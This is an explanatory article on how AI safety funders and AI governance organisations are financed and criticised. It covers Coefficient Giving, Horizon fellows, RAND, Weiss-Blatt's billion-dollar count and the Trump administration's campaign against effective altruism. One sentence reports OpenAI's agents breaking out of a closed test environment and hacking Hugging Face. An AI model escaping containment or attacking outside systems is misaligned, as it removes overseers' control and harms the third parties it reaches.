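# Ideology, funding and independence: how AI governance organisations and their safety funders are labelled

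## The organisations, their funders and what "capture" means

AI governance organisations are bodies outside government that try to shape rules or oversight for artificial intelligence through research, advice, evaluation, training or campaigning. Many of the American ones depend on grants from safety funders, the donors and foundations that pay for work on severe risks from advanced AI. Critics call these groups ideological and say the donors have captured them, but people in the dispute often mean different things by "ideological" and "captured".

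The organisations do different kinds of work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is a research institute that publishes analysis for officials and compiles data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a government fellowship that trains specialists in emerging technology and pays for them to work for a limited term in congressional offices and federal agencies. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a model evaluator, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and hacked the developer site Hugging Face, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on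 a $36m grant*.

Advocacy groups press lawmakers directly. The AI Policy Institute publishes opinion polls on AI, and *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that the institute had met two dozen lawmakers within three months of its launch. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that spends money on elections, and Fortune (2025) described it at its launch as a $100 million network. It supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation and opposes those it thinks hold the industry back. It is not part of the safety cause, but it also tries to shape the rules for AI.

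### Where the money comes from

The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends grants, most of which are paid for by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), put the 2025 total at more than $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. That total covers global health and farm animals as well as AI. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for grant seekers, estimates about $400 million for AI alone in 2025, based on the published grants of two Coefficient funds. The estimate could be too high, because one of the funds also covers other catastrophes, or too low, because it leaves out unpublished grants.

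AI grantmaking has grown quickly, though the figures are rough. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field, puts Open Philanthropy's total AI funding up to 2023 at $330 million. A 2026 Coefficient hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, forecasts around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in that year alone. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation is on track to give $2 billion in total in 2026, and TNW reports that about half of this goes to global health charities. Together these figures would leave nothing for farm animals or science, so at least one of them must be imprecise. Even so, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated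 share" of the field's philanthropy, and names CSET, RAND and Redwood among its grantees.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives on a smaller scale through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of evaluators rates the applications, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $34.33 million in grants, and for 2026 the fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. The 2025 recommendations include $548,000 for METR, $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. They also include $311,000 for SaferAI, whose founder, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the history above, an example of how hard it is to find people who know this field in detail and are wholly outside it.

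The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but most of its wealth comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who in 2021 donated cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that received 26 per cent of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, has a much larger fortune. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion and noted that the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor (2026), promised at least $1 billion over the following year for causes including medical research and jobs. The part of this work closest to safety is a programme on "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, young people's use of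 AI and the safety of models themselves. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, put the programme's first grants at more than $130 million.

AI companies and their staff also give directly. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to an allied super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Far more may follow, as Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on investors' $380 billion valuation of the company. Transformer, a news site, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. TNW reported that in May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of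 the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation at roughly $370 billion.

Technology investors pay for most of the campaign against strict regulation. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on federal filings, shows that Leading the Future had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026. Four people gave $75 million of this. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

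Older foundations instead fund work on bias, workers' rights, surveillance and the power of technology companies. In 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* set out a five-year plan for democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Spread evenly, the $500 million comes to $100 million a year, about a quarter of the bulletin's estimate for Coefficient's AI grants in 2025. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from the shared fund, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two prominent critics of the AI industry.

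### Effective altruism

Much of the argument about safety funders concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save strangers far away. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to compare charities by their results, and two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income. Some members came to believe that the largest stakes lie in the long-term future, a view known as longtermism. Together with the overlapping "rationalist" community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent machines since the 2000s,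 they made AI one of the movement's main causes. EA's most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 and who was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Groups that had counted on his grants lost them, and some had to return money they had already received. Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures and still funds EA institutions, though Berger told Smith that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement.

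### What US law allows and what it makes public

An American group's legal form determines how much political activity it can engage in and how much outsiders can learn about its donors. The names 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) refer to paragraphs of the tax code.

| Form | What it may do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Research, education and a limited amount of lobbying. It may not support or oppose candidates. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. | A yearly public return with income, spending, senior salaries and grants. Private foundations must name their donors; public charities may leave the names out of the public copy. |
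| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Unlimited lobbying for its cause, and election work so long as this is not its main activity. | A similar yearly return, in most cases with no public list of donors. |
| Super PAC | Unlimited fundraising and spending for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. | Regular reports to the Federal Election Commission that name everyone who gives more than $200 a year. |

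Many groups combine these forms. For example, the Center for AI Safety is a charity, and its sister body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying. Tallinn's 2025 funding round included recommendations of $289,000 for the charity and $772,000 for the action fund.

When a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's reports name the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors. People usually use "dark money" to mean political spending by a body that does not have to name its donors. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), and so is Build American AI, which Citation Needed lists as part of the Leading the Future network. This makes totals hard to check. Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, about $50 million more than its own filings show up to the following March. The affiliates may have raised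 the difference, or part of it may be pledges, but the super PAC's filings do not show which.

### Two senses of "ideological"

An organisation is ideological in the descriptive sense if it follows a shared, fairly stable set of beliefs and values, as trade unions, church charities and free-market think tanks do. In this sense, the label is not a criticism. Matsakis came close to this usage in 2023 by placing two new AI policy groups in the "same broad ideological tradition", a tradition concerned above all with AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on Earth.

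To call a group ideological in the critical sense is to accuse it of holding beliefs that it does not revise in response to evidence, or that serve an interest it does not acknowledge. A mission statement is often enough to show that a group is ideological in the descriptive sense, but the accusation requires evidence about how the group behaves when the facts go against it or about who gains from its views. A writer can easily prove the descriptive claim and then write as though they had proved the critical one.

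### Three kinds of capture

"Capture" began as a theory about how regulation bends towards the interests of the industry that the regulator is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, because the state can give firms things they cannot get by themselves, such as subsidies, protection from new competitors or fixed prices. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. Each member of the public loses too little to organise against the bargain, while each firm gains enough to fight for it.

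James Kwak, a legal scholar who wrote about American financial regulators after the 2008 crisis, thought officials could come to share an industry's views without being offered a bribe or a job. In his account of cultural capture, they adopt the opinions of people they identify with, people whose status they respect, and people they know socially. Because they sincerely believe they are serving the public, cultural capture is very hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion.

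People who allege ideological capture suspect the organisations around a regulator rather than the regulator itself. They claim that an organisation draws its conclusions from the worldview of its funders or community regardless of the evidence, and this claim can hold even if no industry profits.

Suppose a state office that licenses AI models demands safety tests so expensive that only the three largest companies can afford them. This is regulatory capture if those companies lobbied for the rule to shut out smaller rivals and one of them had promised the head of the office a job. It is cultural capture if there was no lobbying or promise, but the officials studied with the companies' engineers, admire them, see them at weekends, and treat their judgement that the tests are reasonable as the expert view. In a third case, the officials have no ties to the companies and rely on a think tank's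 report. The think tank is ideologically captured, even if the rule costs its donor money, if the donor and the researchers were certain from the start that AI threatens human survival and would have recommended the same tests whatever their research had found.

The rule is the same in every case, and it would also be the same if the models were dangerous and the office had got the answer right. Nobody can therefore identify capture from the rule alone. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need evidence about job offers, friendships, or how the think tank handles findings its donor dislikes.

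The debate over AI governance organisations has four sides. Critics in the technology industry and the Trump administration say that safety funders run an ideological network that spreads exaggerated fears to control AI. Other critics, many of whom research the harms AI does now, say that safety money ends up serving the AI companies. Some people inside the safety field complain that a few donors decide which ideas get attention. Defenders of the organisations reply that the soundness of an argument about AI risk doesn't depend on who paid for it.

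## The charge that safety funders run an ideological network

The best-known advocates of this charge are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. Conservative news outlets have pursued parts of it, and in September 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration took it up. The charge also has supporters outside American conservatism. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, argues that the debate about existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, "did not arise organically", and points to the same donors.

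The charge is that a few very rich people, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, before his conviction, Sam Bankman-Fried, share the unusual belief that preventing an AI catastrophe matters more than almost anything else. They pay for research, government staff, campaigns and journalism that reflect this belief. Suppose a senator reads a think tank's report on dangerous AI, asks a staff expert whether it is right, hears a professor testify and then finds the same warning in a newspaper. If one foundation paid for the report, the expert's salary, the professor's laboratory and the reporter's grant, the senator may have heard something closer to one opinion than to four independent ones. The senator votes for a stricter law, and voters never learn why the idea seemed so widely accepted.

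The charge does not depend on anyone lying. If an oil family paid for energy researchers, congressional energy staff and energy reporters all at once, most people would want to know, even if all of them were honest. Weiss-Blatt makes a modest request along these lines in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, asking journalists who report a warning about AI to find out who is giving it, what beliefs shaped it and who pays for the work.

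Public records support the claims about funding. There is much less evidence that the groups coordinate what they say, and the claims that they changed laws or public opinion are mostly inference.

### The Horizon fellowship

Much of what outsiders know about the staff placements comes from a Politico investigation of October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of fellows. The arrangement is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the agencies.

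Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees, and at the think tanks RAND and CSET.

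The critics in Politico's reporting were mostly academics and ethics specialists, and their objections differed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She thought the network was better coordinated than its opponents because its members all believed the same things. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the placements with the influence network that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had built in Washington. He complained that "it's all kind of hidden". Both also made a separate charge, that licences would protect the largest AI companies.

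The ethics specialists cared less about what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

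Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy while setting up their own organisation. He told Politico that even then Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both men noted that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science pay for similar fellows. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

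The most awkward evidence for the two organisations is a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview, and the phrase about shared interests no longer appears on Horizon's web page. The document is some evidence that the fellowship's designers looked for sympathetic people when it began, but not that Horizon still does.

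It is harder to tell whether the fellows changed any law. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and at least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Nobody showed that a senator took a position because of a fellow. Senators may also have taken on fellows because they already cared about AI. Supporters and critics of the fellowship agreed that Congress badly lacked technical staff, which would explain the demand for fellows whatever the donors believed.

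In 2025 the Washington Examiner returned to the subject with *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This time it questioned the fellows' influence on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Horizon's own profiles, which the Examiner cited, one fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to put American buyers ahead of foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

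The Examiner also reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant, and that millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation passes on money from wealthy clients, so an outsider cannot easily tell whose money Horizon received. The article treats Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as separate supporters, though most of the money behind both came from the same couple.

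Other details in the same article make the fellowship look less like part of a movement. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. The Examiner acknowledged that national security hawks also support export controls, so a fellow's support for such controls is weak evidence of a link to effective altruism. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

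The Examiner quoted Stretton's complaint that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which Politico had printed two years earlier. But in 2023 the critics worried that the fellows would help leading AI companies, whereas the 2025 article concerned a policy that reduces American chipmakers' foreign sales. Writers have used the same placements to support both arguments. The placements show that a funder with strong views gained access to lawmakers, but they do not show whose interests it served or what it achieved.

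### RAND and Jason Matheny

RAND is a large research institute that advises the US government. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had earlier been the founding director of CSET and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. CSET received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. In September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic, in a role RAND described as financially disinterested.

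Critics who allege a plan often cite a talk Matheny gave to effective altruists in 2017, when he worked at IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Fox News quoted it at length in September 2025. Matheny said that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" that effective altruists should be picking, and that even fairly junior officials could have "incredible influence". He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks to influence the government from outside.

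The talk is good evidence that Matheny, an important figure in the network, wanted people who shared his values to enter government and saw think tanks as a route to influence. He stated this ambition openly. A former Defense Department official, whom Fox News did not name, went further and alleged that Matheny had since been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who shared his fears, and had set out to "infiltrate" think tanks and government offices. The article lists no hires and does not explain how Matheny chose them, so the allegation rests on the official's word.

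RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants a wide range of views and encourages talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson also said that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND looks at AI, and that much of its work now concerns parts of Trump's AI plan, such as secure data centres and model evaluation. This reply does not fully address the 2017 quotations, in which Matheny was recruiting effective altruists in particular. But a talk he gave before joining RAND cannot show how RAND hires or reaches its conclusions.

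An email Politico obtained comes closer to showing influence out of public view. In April 2023, the month of the first grant, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent a detailed plan for AI licensing to several people at the Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic group. He wrote that the plan was "not a RAND report" and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He also asked the recipients to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. It denied that Open Philanthropy's money had affected its recommendations.

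The email shows a researcher at an institute known for neutral analysis lobbying privately for a specific policy, or doing something very like it. It does not show that a donor told the researcher to do so. RAND's leaders also supported such policies openly, and Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. The timing of the grant suggests that the donor may have had some influence, but Matheny was a prominent effective altruist long before it, and Politico describes Alstott as a well-known one, so both may have favoured licensing without the grant.

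RAND also contributed to Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Fox News cited earlier Politico reporting that RAND officials had helped write it. RAND answered that Matheny had no role in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied technical expertise at policymakers' request. According to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting shortly before the order came out that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming executive action. Both statements can be true, because RAND could inform the order without Matheny drafting it. This is the best-documented case of a grantee contributing to policy, but the White House asked for the help, and nobody has shown which provisions would have been different without it.

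Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and later ended the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. By October 2026 the country was further from governing AI than a few years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). If the network aimed to control federal policy, it was having little success.

### How Weiss-Blatt counted a billion dollars

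The Horizon and RAND cases concern a few institutions, but Weiss-Blatt set out to show the size of the whole field. She wrote an academic book on how the press turned against technology companies, and her publications include a 2024 report on "AI technopanic" for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light rules for new technology. She is therefore a participant in the argument, but others can check her method.

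She first added up grants, and in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, an article for Techdirt, she put effective altruist spending on AI existential risk since 2014 at half a billion dollars. Her figures came from the funders' websites and two public donation databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller shares from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the effective altruist Long-Term Future Fund. She left out grants for nearer problems such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. The total is plausible, since Campos and Schiff separately counted $330 million from Open Philanthropy alone.

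The step from half a billion to a billion is weaker. In a post on X, Weiss-Blatt explained that neither her $500 million estimate nor a second summary, which came to $883 million, included Vitalik Buterin's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gives

$$500 + 665 = 1{,}165 \quad\text{and}\quad 883 + 665 = 1{,}548$$

in millions of dollars, which she gave as roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion and summed up as "over $1 Billion".

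The sum combines grants that funders paid out over about a decade with the value of Buterin's gift on the day it arrived. That gift makes up more than half of the lower total, and an institute can keep such a gift for years before spending it. Recipients also returned some of the FTX money after the exchange collapsed. It is therefore fair to describe the sum as a billion dollars received or granted, but not as a billion dollars spent on warning the public, especially as the grants also paid for technical research. The figure is probably now too low because of Coefficient Giving's more recent grants.

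Weiss-Blatt also mapped hundreds of entities in the "ecosystem", drawing partly on a directory that the AI safety community publishes about itself. *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories and keeps a "graveyard" for discontinued ones. A reader commented under the announcement that Weiss-Blatt's newsletter had just used the map. The community was openly advertising this network to newcomers and donors. But her complaint about the press is that a person who reads one group's warning in a newspaper will probably never see the directory.

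In her Freethink essay she goes further and holds Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried responsible for "the proliferation of hundreds of organizations". To establish this, she would have to match the directory against the grant lists and find out how many groups would exist without the three donors. A listing in the directory shows that a group works on AI safety, but the group may have another funder or none. Weiss-Blatt gave an example in a December 2025 article that described Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, as loosely organised volunteers, unlike the well-funded organisations around it.

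### Do the groups speak with one voice?

Weiss-Blatt's best evidence of coordination is a grant description. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary film, she reported that the Future of Life Institute had given the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The film presents the centre's co-founder, Tristan Harris, as someone between the optimists and the pessimists. Viewers who knew about the grant would judge his role differently. The description shows that at least one funder paid to make these groups' messages more consistent, though it also suggests that the messages were not consistent already.

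Her other evidence is ambiguous. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, boasting in 2024 that the forum's ideas had clearly influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Most of his examples are people who read the forum's essays or went to related events. They support the claim that a small community greatly influenced the industry, but suggest that it did so mainly by persuasion. Weiss-Blatt also argues in the Freethink essay that the "doomers" have switched from talking about extinction to talking about national security in order to make the same proposals more acceptable. Some groups may well have done this. But if critics treat both the old argument and the new one as evidence of the same hidden agenda, no change in what a group says could count in its favour.

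Other writers have extended the charge to journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI, of paying for frightening coverage in major newsrooms, at an average of more than $7,600 an article. Grants of that size could affect which stories a newsroom has time for. To show that the grants also make the stories more frightening, a critic would have to compare the funded stories with what the same newsrooms publish without such grants.

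### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks gave these findings a much larger audience. He had already attacked the network in May 2025 on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. According to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*, he called its members "committed leftists" and "Trump haters" who wanted to give the government as much power as possible. Critics have some evidence for the claim about the members' politics, since a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum found that about 70 per cent of the effective altruism movement's members lean left. The claim fits the grants and placements less well, because Horizon had more fellows in Republican offices than in Democratic ones and Tallinn's fund supported the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation.

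In November 2025 Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X and blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, describes his argument that "propaganda money", above all from Open Philanthropy, had paid for a global publicity campaign about godlike AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He has also accused Anthropic of using the resulting fear to win regulation that suits it.

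The poll cannot show that donor funding made Americans distrust AI, as Sacks wanted it to, because China and the United States also differ in their economies, media and governments, any of which could affect how people feel about AI. Sacks would have a better case if Americans had become more distrustful after seeing material that the donors funded, or if people in otherwise similar countries without such funding trusted AI more. Weiss-Blatt's research could not provide this evidence, because she counted money and organisations and did not measure what readers came to believe.

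Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors may have manufactured some of the distrust, but not most of it. Open Philanthropy answered that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum recognise those risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Sacks was still blaming the "complex" for consumers' bad opinion of AI and had recently started his own AI super PAC.

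### The charge reaches the government

By the summer of 2026 critics also worried about money that donors had not yet given. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) warned in August that stock market listings could free well over $100 billion that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to charity. More than 1,200 employees of the two companies had just signed a statement urging the White House to slow their employers down.

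Fear of AI then became national news in early September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post introduced millions of people to the odds of extinction that AI researchers discuss among themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

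The administration answered by attacking effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The office's head, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump compared people who warn about AI with those who warn about climate change, and promised that the public would soon learn they were working for people hostile to American interests, whom he did not name. Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration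 was casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

A week later Axios obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that a political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser does not work for the White House, so the memo does not state government policy. It says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the network's builders. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" also names Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to lead Open Philanthropy.

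These connections are real, but much of the memo depends on association. The adviser lists views on abortion, veganism, animals and the rights of "digital minds" that conservatives are likely to find repellent but, as Curi and Caputo noted, does not directly tie those views to Amodei. Both Amodeis have denied being effective altruists, and Anthropic has worked to distance itself from the movement. Critics may reasonably doubt these denials because many of the company's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism. But the adviser mainly invites readers to dislike a group of people, whereas Weiss-Blatt at least started from grants that readers can look up.

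The calls for a slowdown are also hard to explain under this theory. Altman, Hassabis and Musk run rival companies with far more money than any safety funder, so grants are unlikely to explain why they agreed with Amodei. A defender of the theory could reply that they had all absorbed the same ideas years before, as Habryka boasted. But then the network's influence would come more from its arguments than from its money, and critics would have to show that those arguments are wrong.

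Not everyone in the administration blamed effective altruists for the demand for oversight. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that in May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump to drop a planned order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were unhappy that the order was dropped. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could cripple the banks, a reason for oversight that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction.

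The campaign had practical effects in the autumn. In late September, the Los Angeles Times reported, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a 308-word voluntary pact under which the companies are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor themselves. On 6 October the Washington Post described how Trump's allies were sidelining safety groups, according to a Chinese summary in World Journal, *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*. The administration had accepted some of the groups' recommendations, but its allies wanted large consulting firms to check AI systems instead of the nonprofits that had worked with the companies for years. Sacks argued on his podcast that this was a job for professional auditors. He had already singled out the model evaluator METR as too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced an external evaluation team with the consulting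 firm Accenture, though the timing does not prove that Sacks's post was the reason. Trump also appointed Sacks and Michael to a new "Super Intelligence Force".

If the campaign aimed to make the public less afraid of AI, it had not worked by late September. Nolan and Forlini (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. They cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Brad Carson, co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Post that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation, and that public opinion was on the advocates' side.

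## The charge that safety money serves the AI companies

Sacks says safety funders hold the AI industry back, but many scholars and critics of the technology companies think the same funders help it. In their view, warnings about all-powerful machines make the companies that build them look important, strict rules keep out smaller competitors, and some safety donors get richer as the companies grow. All this could happen without any deal between donors and companies, and even if everyone involved sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. Researchers have documented the AI safety community and its funding in some detail, but have much less evidence that the companies gain from it.

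### An "epistemic community"

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team began in 2022 by looking at grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to see who worked on AI safety, and also interviewed people in the field.

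The study covers four activities: community building through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. The careers site 80,000 Hours, for example, ranks problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are, and its job board has listed positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government. Researchers post their work on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community always has a voice in debates about AI.

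Most of the people Ahmed interviewed were "very earnest", and some of them were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. Others came for the money, and she told Justin Hendrix, in his *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy themselves out of teaching and never asked what the donor believed. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

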